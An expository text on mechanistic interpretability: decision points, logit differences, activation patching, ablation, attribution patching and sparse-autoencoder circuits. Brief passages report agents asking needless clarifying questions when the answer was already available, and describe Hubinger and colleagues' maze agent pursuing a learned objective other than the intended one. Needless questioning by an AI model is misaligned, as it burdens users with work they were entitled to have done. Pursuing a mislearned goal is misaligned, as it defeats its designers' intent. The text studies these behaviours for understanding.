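# Identifying the internal features that causally drive a model's choices

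## What does it mean to explain a model by its individual choices?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks to explain what the networks do. People design the training procedure, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network carries out, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. One way is to study the network's choices one at a time. A researcher finds a place where the network had to pick between a few identifiable options, then looks for the internal variable that led it to pick one. This approach is of most interest for models that may have no central goal or plan.

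*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes a choice small enough to study this way. A user tells an agent (a language model that can take actions as well as write) to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the workspace holds exactly one such draft. The agent can ship it or ask which draft the user means, and most of the models in the experiment usually ask. The question does little harm, but a person has to answer it even though the answer was already in the workspace.

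To make the choice measurable, the experimenters allow only a one-line reply, which either names an item to act on or asks a question. They also pair each request with an identically worded one in a different workspace, where it really is ambiguous. The one-line format gives the choice a single *decision point*, a place in a model's run where it must pick between identifiable options. Here it is the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one), just before the model commits to acting or asking. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, similarly use the first token of the reply, which is a special marker if the model calls an external tool and ordinary text if it answers directly. For a network that steers through a maze, every fork in the path is a decision point.

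Counting a model's replies partly explains its choices. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, gave ten models matched scenarios. In one about clearing out storage, the models acted in 54% of trials and asked in 46%, and six of the ten gave the same answer in all five of their trials. These figures show which way a model leans and how consistently. But two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and finding those reasons requires examining the models' internals.

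### Inside the model at the fork

While a network processes a prompt it computes a long series of vectors, and any of these vectors, or a single number in one, is an *activation*. A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can edit on its own: one neuron, say, or an attention head, which moves information between token positions, or the whole output of a layer. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector after the last layer is therefore a sum:

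$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the token itself, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what that layer's feed-forward block adds. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name this additive form as one of the main reasons transformers lend themselves to mechanistic analysis.

A *feature* is a direction in these activations, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers take to represent one property of the input or the pending output, such as "this request is ambiguous" or "the reply will be a question". Directions are often a better unit than neurons because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain. Researchers find candidate features by comparing activations on two kinds of prompt, or by using a sparse autoencoder, a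 small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The survey uses "feature" only for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect it. Experimenters usually have to start with a direction that only correlates with something, then test whether the model's output depends on it.

At the end of the run the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*. Write $u_{act}$ and $u_{ask}$ for the weight vectors that turn the final residual stream into scores for the two possible openings. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the *logit difference* is

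$$\Delta = z_{act} - z_{ask} = (u_{act} - u_{ask}) \cdot h_L$$

The sign of $\Delta$ shows which option the model favours, and its size shows how strongly. Under ordinary sampling, the odds of acting over asking are $e^{\Delta}$, so acting is about seven times as likely as asking when $\Delta = 2$, and equally likely when $\Delta = 0$. Since $h_L$ is a sum, $\Delta$ is also a sum, with a term for everything that any layer has added. Each term measures only a direct effect on $\Delta$. An early component also changes what later layers compute, and this indirect effect may be larger.

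Papers use these terms differently. The "logit gap" of Gong and colleagues compares the score of a single option, the tool call, between two sets of prompts (32.28 on average in one set, 25.11 in the other), rather than the scores of two options on the same prompt.

### A stored goal or many heuristics

Whether it makes sense to explain a model choice by choice depends on what a competent model is like. The introduction to a 2023 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP begins with the question of whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

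*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the goal-and-search picture precisely. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer and the cap itself runs none.

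An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how finding a stored objective would help an investigator predict a model's choices. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Training rewards it for reaching doors, but an agent that headed for red things would have earned the same reward. The agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It will competently reach a blue door if it searches for routes to doors, or a red object if it searches for routes to red things. Anyone who had found the objective inside the network could have predicted which it would reach, in this maze and any number of others. Hubinger and colleagues expect behaviour under changed conditions to follow the internal objective because the network computes its behaviour from that objective. They add in a footnote that they are assuming search produces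 coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

Suppose instead that training left the agent with hundreds of separate rules, such as "turn towards red", "avoid dead ends" and "prefer long corridors". Each of these is a *heuristic*, a simple rule that fires on a pattern and pushes towards an answer that is often but not always right. In the training mazes the rules mostly agree, and the agent looks as if it were seeking doors. In the maze with blue doors the rules conflict, and the agent's path depends on which of them fire there and how strongly. The agent has no objective to find, and a search of the network for "doors" or "red things" would turn up at most a part of some of the rules. A *heuristic-driven model* is one whose competence comes from many such rules acting together, with no separable goal and planner.

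Shard theory is the best-developed version of this picture in AI alignment writing. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it to explain human values. According to a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, they hold that these values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, formed by reinforcement events (*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, 2022). For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system activates and strengthens the thoughts that led to the meeting, so they are more likely to recur in similar situations.

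*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) extends the account to networks trained by reinforcement. Reward strengthens the computations that were active shortly before it, making them more likely to activate on similar inputs. A shard is a subcircuit that forms this way and steers behaviour. The simplest shards respond to a trigger with a rote sequence of actions and do no planning, as when a baby reaches for a bright red disc that has turned out to be a lollipop. Larger shards chain many of these together, and may come to use a model of the world and bargain with one another. Udell argues that if they bargained perfectly, their combined behaviour would resemble maximising a single blended utility function.

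So the two pictures are better thought of as the ends of a range. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay that splits the theory into separate propositions, describes at one end an agent that does whatever is locally sensible without representing the outcome, and at the other an agent that searches over plans, with many positions in between. Some systems, such as the reinforcement-learning algorithms MuZero and EfficientZero, seem to search for actions with a high predicted value. Where a given model falls in this range has to be determined empirically.

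Shard theory is weak as a theory, and its supporters admit this. Udell thought the attempt would probably not succeed. The essay on its separate claims finds few non-obvious, falsifiable predictions for agents trained purely by reinforcement, and mentions Turner's remark that the word "theory" may have been a mistake. Udell is less confident in the predictions for training on text prediction, which makes up much of a language model's training. The picture of competing, context-triggered rules can still be useful without the account of how they arise.

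This kind of explanation does require the rules to be separable, and they may not be. Each training update could alter the whole network slightly and shift the odds of every action at once. The result would be one large circuit, and a "heuristic" would be a regularity in its behaviour rather than a distinct part of its machinery. The evidence is mixed. In image classifiers, curve detectors feed fur detectors, which feed dog detectors, and each higher feature draws on so many lower ones that it is hard to isolate any of them. In transformers, researchers have found fairly self-contained circuits for narrow tasks, such as a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern in the prompt, and the additive residual stream may encourage this modularity.

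Heuristics can compete over how to interpret a request as well as over what to do. In the case of Sam's draft, one rule might push towards asking because several items are present, while another pushes towards acting because a name matches. Or the rules might compete over whether the request is ambiguous, and the reply would follow from that judgment. Both arrangements could produce the same replies, but a researcher would have to edit different features in each case to change those replies.

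If a model is driven by heuristics, the question "what does it want?" has at best a loose answer that summarizes its behavior so far. The question "what caused this choice?" still has a definite answer, because the model picked an option at the decision point and some of its activations made the difference. We can measure their effect with the logit difference. Even in one large circuit, some edits will flip the choice and others will not, although the variable that flips it may not correspond to a tidy rule. The question also applies to a model that plans, since a planner has decision points too, and the cause of its choice may trace back to an objective. But explaining a single choice is less general than finding an objective, since the cause of one reply about Sam's draft explains only that reply, while the maze agent's objective would have applied to every maze.

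### Three claims about a choice

To recover some of that generality, researchers have to move from single findings to broader ones, and the evidence they need changes as the findings broaden.

The most modest claim is that *a feature tipped this choice*, which means that it changed the outcome and did not merely contribute to it. Suppose that a feature pushes the logit difference by 0.5 towards asking. If the difference would otherwise have been 3 in favour of acting, the agent still acts. If it would have been 0.2, the feature makes the agent ask instead. To support the claim, a researcher has to change the feature in that same run, leave the rest of the input alone and see the choice flip. The researcher also has to check that random edits of the same size do not flip it.

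Activations that predict a model's choice don't necessarily cause it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), activations from the end of a model's reasoning predicted how decisive its choice of action would be, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on held-out cases. Pushing the same activations along a direction associated with a particular action then produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. This is a reason for caution about inferring causation from a good readout, but it doesn't quite show that a single variable can be readable and have no effect, because the readout concerned how settled the choice was and the push concerned which action it would be.

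A broader claim is that *the model relies on this feature across a class of choices*. Supporting it requires defining the class beforehand, testing the same edit on cases not used to find the feature, and counting how often the edit works. Without these steps, a researcher can easily mistake one of several causes for the general one. For example, an agent might ask a question in one run because the wording is vague and in another because two items look alike. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish circuits that explain the answer to a single query from circuits that explain a capability, which they define by a dataset of queries.

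Much then depends on how the dataset was built. For each of their main models, Gong and colleagues built 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss", and set aside 200 of the pairs for testing. But they kept only pairs in which changing the verb switched the model between calling a tool and answering directly. Success on the 200 test pairs is therefore evidence only about choices that a verb can determine. To draw conclusions about tool calls in general, they also had to test other tools and requests without any such verb.

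The most ambitious claim, and the one that matters most for safety, is that *a collection of such findings predicts new choices*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting behaviour in novel situations among the field's uses, and calls it "difficult (arguably impossible)" without an understanding of the internals. To test the claim, a researcher would write down predictions before running the model on inputs unlike those behind the findings, then compare them with the guesses of a forecaster who has seen only the model's past behaviour. The researcher's predictions can easily fail to beat the forecaster's. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which tools for reading activations gave no advantage over transcripts alone in predicting what models would do in altered situations.

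Predicting a model's choice in a new situation takes more than a list of features. If some features push towards asking and others towards acting, one also has to know how the pushes combine, and that no unlisted feature will fire for the first time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says the field still needs a clearer theory of how low-level circuits compose into higher-level capabilities. The successes so far also give little basis for extrapolating to agents. Most come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, as *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out. Most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one specific token, according to Barez and colleagues, but an agent that ships the wrong draft, finds the mistake and recalls the draft may produce hundreds of tokens.

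## How is the causal effect of an internal component on one choice measured?

The standard experiment compares two nearly identical inputs that lead to different choices. Suppose that in input $x$, a user asks an agent to ship Sam's draft, and the workspace lists one draft for Sam and one for Kim. In the contrast input $x'$, the request is the same but both drafts are for Sam. A sensible agent acts on $x$ but asks for clarification on $x'$. Let $L$ be the logit for acting minus the logit for asking, and suppose that $L(x) = 3$ and $L(x') = -2$. Only one word differs between the inputs, so the whole change of 5 starts at that word and reaches the decision point through the network's components. The experiment measures how much of that change passes through a given component.

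### Total, indirect and direct effects

Let $c$ be a component and $c(x)$ the value it takes when the model processes $x$. Write $L(x';\, c \leftarrow c(x))$ for the logit difference when the model processes $x'$ but the experimenter sets $c$ to its value from $x$. Then:

$$\text{total effect} = L(x) - L(x')$$

$$\text{indirect effect through } c = L(x';\, c \leftarrow c(x)) - L(x')$$

$$\text{direct effect} = L(x;\, c \leftarrow c(x')) - L(x')$$

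The component $c$ is treated as a *mediator*, an internal variable through which the input affects the choice. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the old input and changes only $c$, setting it to the value it takes under the new input. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter switches to the new input but holds $c$ at its old value.

These definitions follow Judea Pearl's 2001 work on causal mediation analysis. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that occurs through the aspirin from the rest.

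*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. It studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%. The paper reports effects as ratios of the odds of one pronoun over the other, and the logarithm of those odds is a logit difference. The logit difference, "he" minus "she", goes from about -2.0 to 2.6, a total effect of 4.6. Researchers can measure both outcomes because they can run the same model on both inputs, whereas a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug. In a related test on ambiguous pronouns, intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 was enough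 to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

This direct effect includes every effect that bypasses $c$, even those that pass through other components, so it is not the direct contribution of $c$ to the final score.

Course notes such as Northeastern's *Week 5* give the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. That is exact in a linear system. In general, the identity that always holds is

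$$L(x) - L(x') = \text{direct effect} + \big[L(x) - L(x;\, c \leftarrow c(x'))\big]$$

The bracketed term is the drop in $L$ when the experimenter starts from $x$ and removes what $c$ carried. It equals the indirect effect only if changing $c$ has the same effect on $L$ regardless of the state of the rest of the network. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear.

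### Patching in two directions

Researchers measure the indirect effect by *activation patching*, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on $x$ and save $c(x)$.
2. Run the model on $x'$ and record $L(x')$.
3. Run the model on $x'$ again, overwrite $c$ with the saved value, let the later layers recompute, and record the new $L$.

Suppose the third run gives $L = 0.5$. The indirect effect is then $0.5 - (-2) = 2.5$, and as a share of the total effect it is

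$$\frac{0.5 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{2.5}{5} = 0.5$$

The component therefore accounts for half the effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this normalised score, which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the behaviour. Here the patch also flips the choice, raising the probability of acting from 12% to 62% when only the two options are counted. Had $L(x)$ been 1 and $L(x')$ been -4, restoring half the effect would have raised $L$ only to -1.5, and the agent would still have asked.

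The experimenter can also do the reverse, running the model on $x$ and overwriting $c$ with $c(x')$. Restoring a component's value is called "denoising" and removing it is called "noising", and the two can give quite different results. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), denoising shows whether the component's value is sufficient to bring a behaviour back, and noising shows whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour going.

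Suppose the agent acts only when component A signals a matching name and component B signals that the user has permission to ship, and the contrast input changes both signals. Restoring only one of them does not bring the action back, because the agent needs both. But removing either signal from the run on $x$ makes the agent ask instead of act. An experimenter who only restored components one at a time would therefore miss both A and B. If either signal were enough by itself, removing one would change nothing, but restoring one would bring the action back.

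The effect of a patch also depends on where the component sits in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects the head's output. Removing patches identify the head, the neuron and both words. A successful restoring patch therefore identifies a point that the relevant information passes through, possibly after a long chain of computation.

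*Path patching* tests whether one component affects the choice through another. An ordinary patch to component A changes everything downstream. If the choice changes, A may work through a later component B, or A may write directly to the output while B only amplifies or dampens the result. Each layer's input is a sum that includes A's output, so the experimenter can replace A's term in B's input and keep the original term everywhere else. If the choice still changes by the full amount, A works through B. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, credits Wang and colleagues with using path patching to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending the method to any number of paths. Path patching requires many more experiments than ordinary patching, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream, moving to smaller components, and testing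 paths last.

### Removing a component without a matched input

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, and some forms of it need no contrast input. *Zero ablation* sets the component to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a dataset, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on another input. Patching in the removing direction is resample ablation with a matched input.

Setting a component to zero may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, because zero has no special meaning for most components. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for models that score answers, reserves zero ablation for cases where no contrasting pair is available. Replacing a component's value with its mean can be just as unnatural. If a component is always either 1 or -1, its mean may be 0, a value it never takes. Resampling uses only values that occur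 in practice, although these can still clash with the rest of the context.

The methods also remove different information. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing a component removes any information it carried about all three. Patching in its value from "The Louvre is in" changes only what depends on the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes what depends on the language. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation in most situations for this reason. With any kind of removal, other components may compensate, so a small drop in $L$ doesn't prove that a component was unimportant.

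*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends combining the methods. The case for a mechanism is strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the result holds on new examples. The experimenter should also patch unrelated states as a control.

### What the contrast and the metric decide

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. In the example of Sam's draft, the contrast changes how many drafts match, so patching finds components that encode that number. If the contrast workspace held no draft for Sam, patching would find components that detect whether the name matches any draft. Neither contrast would reveal the components that detect a request to ship something. The agent needs these components to do the task, but they behave the same on both inputs.

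Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fix a contrasting input for every test item in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because they argue that the contrast largely defines the task. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the contrasting input replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model picks the right name over a random name, rather than how it produces the right name in the first place.

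The choice of which names to alter can greatly affect which components patching finds. Earlier work on the same kind of sentence had identified three attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John" and measured the logit difference, patching single heads found only one of the three. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

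Researchers have also made contrast inputs by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words (the vectors that represent them at the first layer). On questions of fact, the measured effect in GPT-2 XL's middle layers peaked two to five times as high with this method as with swapping the subject for a similar one. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. On clean sentences, the three name-copying heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas with swapped names they kept their usual pattern with the names' roles reversed. Zhang and Nanda recommend using real alternative prompts where possible.

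The measured effect also depends on the metric. A patch that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. If the contrast run gives the answer a probability of 3%, no patch can lower it by more than three points. Zhang and Nanda found one such attention head only when they measured the logit difference instead of probability.

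The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch scrambles the model until it has no preference between acting and asking, $L$ moves from -2 to 0, and the normalised score wrongly suggests that the patch restored 40% of the effect. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the logit for acting rose or only the logit for asking fell. $L$ also ignores every option outside the pair, such as refusing the request.

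Accuracy changes only when the patch changes the model's answer, so it misses components that contribute to the choice but not enough to flip it. It is better suited to a later check, after the logit difference has identified candidate components, of whether editing them flips the answer.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. Patching every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs, but finer components are far more numerous. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token position.

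Neel Nanda proposed a cheaper estimate, *attribution patching*. Let $f(v) = L(x';\, c \leftarrow v)$ be the logit difference on $x'$ when the component has value $v$. The indirect effect is $f(c(x)) - f(c(x'))$. Near $c(x')$, a straight line approximates $f$:

$$f(c(x)) \approx f(c(x')) + \big(c(x) - c(x')\big) \cdot \nabla f(c(x'))$$

Subtracting $f(c(x'))$ gives the estimate:

$$\text{indirect effect} \approx \big(c(x) - c(x')\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}\right|_{x'}$$

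One backward pass computes the gradient for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass yield estimates for the whole network. To estimate the effect of removing a component, the experimenter takes the gradient at $x$ and reverses the difference.

The estimate fails when $f$ bends between the two values. Suppose that

$$L = 6\max(0,\, c - 1) - 2, \qquad c(x') = 0, \qquad c(x) = 1.5$$

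The component has no effect until it passes a threshold at 1. On $x'$ the score is -2, and restoring the component raises it to $6 \times 0.5 - 2 = 1$, so the true effect is 3. But the gradient at $c = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as $1.5 \times 0 = 0$ and would discard the component as irrelevant. It also overestimates the effect of removing the component, because the gradient at $c = 1.5$ is 6, which gives an estimated drop of 9 when the true drop is 3.

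*Integrated gradients* solves this by averaging the gradient along the path from one value to the other:

$$\big(c(x) - c(x')\big)\int_0^1 f'\big(c(x') + t\,(c(x) - c(x'))\big)\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first two-thirds of the path and 6 for the last third, so its average is 2 and the result is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$, the true effect. For a single component, averaging over the whole path is always exact, because integrating a slope gives the total rise. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a few points on the path. Taking the midpoints of five equal steps gives 3.6 here, and ten steps give 2.7.

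Using a separate path for every component takes a lot of compute, so common versions interpolate between the two inputs instead and collect gradients for all components together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describe this as the remedy for flat gradients. Because all the components then change at once, the average no longer necessarily equals the effect of changing one of them alone.

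### From AtP\* to current practice

An earlier repair, AtP\*, addressed two failures. The first occurs in attention heads, which use a function called softmax to turn scores into weights. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if a patch would change the weight a lot. Kramár and colleagues therefore recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network. The second failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. A small error in either effect can then make the estimate far too small. To prevent this, the researchers blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates. They also advised using the estimates only as a screen, then actually patching the highest-ranked components. This catches components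 whose effects were overestimated, but may miss those that were wrongly ranked too low to be patched.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, which suggests that repairs near the component miss most of it. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = c(x) - c(x')$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. It can be applied once to the whole patch or repeatedly over several smaller steps. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

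| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |

The five-step correction is about as accurate as integrated gradients and takes far less compute. At the size of Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients for each head would have taken about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. But a single correction made the estimates much worse on Pythia, and no method did well on factual recall. A single correction would also fail on the threshold example, which violates the method's smoothness assumption and whose second derivative at $c = 0$ is also zero.

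Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the estimates that look unreliable, judged by comparing the size of the correction with the original estimate. On GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. Attribution patching ranked one attention head 27th, although it ranked 7th by true effect. The method flagged that head's estimate as unreliable, and the correction raised the head to 12th.

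Exact measurements can also correct the estimates for unmeasured components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors for many components have the same sign on a given prompt. They patch a representative sample exactly, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. With 256 exact patches per layer, this reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The reduction on a 32-billion-parameter model was 14% to 18%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons on Gemma, so the correction mostly improves the measured sizes of effects. Corrections learned on some prompts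 don't always transfer to others. They cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for one model on the name task.

Researchers are still trying other approximations. *RelP* (2025), for example, replaces the gradients with coefficients from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, and its estimates track the results of true patching more closely. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best at locating circuits. For one choice and a few hundred heads, patching every head takes little compute, so there is little reason to estimate. With thousands of neurons or features, the evidence favours screening by gradient, patching the leading candidates exactly, and patching a random sample of the rest to check what the screening missed.

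### Patching part of an activation

Everything so far treats a component as a single unit. But the residual stream at one position may hold the number of matching drafts along with much else, and replacing the whole vector changes all of it. If the property occupies a few directions, the experimenter can swap only those. The literature calls such a swap an *interchange intervention* on a subspace. With $h$ for the activation and a matrix $Q$ whose rows are perpendicular directions of unit length, the patched activation is

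$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h(x') + Q^\top Q\,h(x)$$

The first term keeps everything outside the subspace as it was on $x'$, and the second brings in the part inside it from $x$.

*Distributed alignment search*, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns $Q$ from data. The researcher first proposes a simple causal model of the task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed model has two internal variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and answers yes if both are true. Suppose the first input has a price of 5 and bounds of 3 and 8, so the answer is yes, and the second has a price of 4 and bounds of 6 and 9, so "above the lower bound" is false. Copying only that variable's value from the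 second input into the first should change the first input's answer to no.

Training keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts $Q$ until the patched outputs match such predictions over many pairs. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the output matches the prediction. A high score on new pairs is evidence that the subspace plays the role of the proposed variable, which is more specific than finding that some head matters. Distributed alignment search did best among the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared for locating variables of this kind.

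A search for any subspace that produces the desired output can find one that the model doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how a patch can succeed by mixing two unrelated directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates $(u, w)$, with $h(x') = (-1, 0)$ and $h(x) = (1, 0)$. The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the choice through $L = 5w - 2$, but it is zero on both inputs, which actually affect the choice through some other component. The inputs differ along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ because of $u$, but patching along it also changes $w$. The patched activation is $(0, 1)$, and $L$ rises from -2 to 3, as if the patch had restored the entire effect. Patching the whole component instead gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves $L$ at -2, which shows that this component doesn't carry the effect.

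## How is a choice traced to sparse features, and what does the tracing leave out?

Patching can show that one layer's output carries half of the push towards shipping Sam's draft, but not what that output represents. Distributed alignment search can test whether it represents a particular variable, but a researcher has to propose the variable first, and often nobody knows what to propose. Researchers have therefore looked for a ready-made set of small units inside the model, each with one readable meaning, that they can use to describe the path from a prompt to a choice.

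### Why neurons seemed to mix concepts

Early studies of neurons, the obvious unit for tracing a choice, kept finding some that responded to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a transformer, neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, also known as MLP layers. In 2023 Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on how well a rater could explain them, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. Nick Cammarata reports this score in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay that disputes what the field concluded from such results.

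The field's conclusion was *superposition*: a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction that runs across many of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. It can place the concepts 120 degrees apart:

$$v_A = (1,\,0), \qquad v_B = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad v_C = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Both neurons now respond to more than one concept. Later layers can still separate the concepts by taking the dot product with each direction. If only A is present, the results are 1 for A and -0.5 for the others, and a layer that ignores negative values recovers A exactly. If A and B are both present, the result for each is 0.5, half what it should be. The scheme therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once. With thousands of neurons, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, and any two of them interfere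 much less than in this example.

### Rewriting an activation as a few features

If concepts are directions and few are active at a time, a researcher can try to recover them from the activations alone. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation $h$ as

$$h = \sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(h)$$

Here each $v_i$ is a feature's direction, with length 1, $f_i(h) \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with 64 times as many for the small model Pythia-70M.

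Training minimises a sum of two terms, one for accuracy and one for sparsity:

$$\|\varepsilon(h)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter explanations with larger errors. Suppose a feature's true strength in the activation is $a$ and the autoencoder records it as $f$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the autoencoder records a strength of 3 as 2.5 and drops a strength of 0.4. Newer designs penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength, which avoids the shrinkage, but they still drop weak features. Neither loss takes the model's choices into account, so the autoencoder can drop a feature that is strong enough to tip a close decision.

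The autoencoder's directions come unlabeled, so researchers name each feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, or they ask a language model to do this. Human raters found Pythia's features considerably easier to interpret than its neurons.

### From features to a circuit

A single activation may have dozens of active features, most of them irrelevant to the choice under study. Marks and colleagues select the relevant ones by treating every feature as a component to patch. They test this on verb agreement, where the model should continue "The girl that the teacher sees" with "has" and "The girls that the teacher sees" with "have".

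To trace how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, researchers first insert trained autoencoders throughout the model. These split each activation into a set of features plus an error term, which is also treated as a component. The researchers then run many pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each feature, they use integrated gradients to estimate its indirect effect on the difference in log probability between the singular and plural verb forms. They keep the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold, and use a similar estimate to decide which connections between them to keep. The result is a *circuit*, a graph of features that runs from the subject to the verb.

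To test a circuit $C$, they mean-ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives on new sentences. With $m$ for the average verb score, $M$ for the whole model and $\emptyset$ for a model with every component mean-ablated, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

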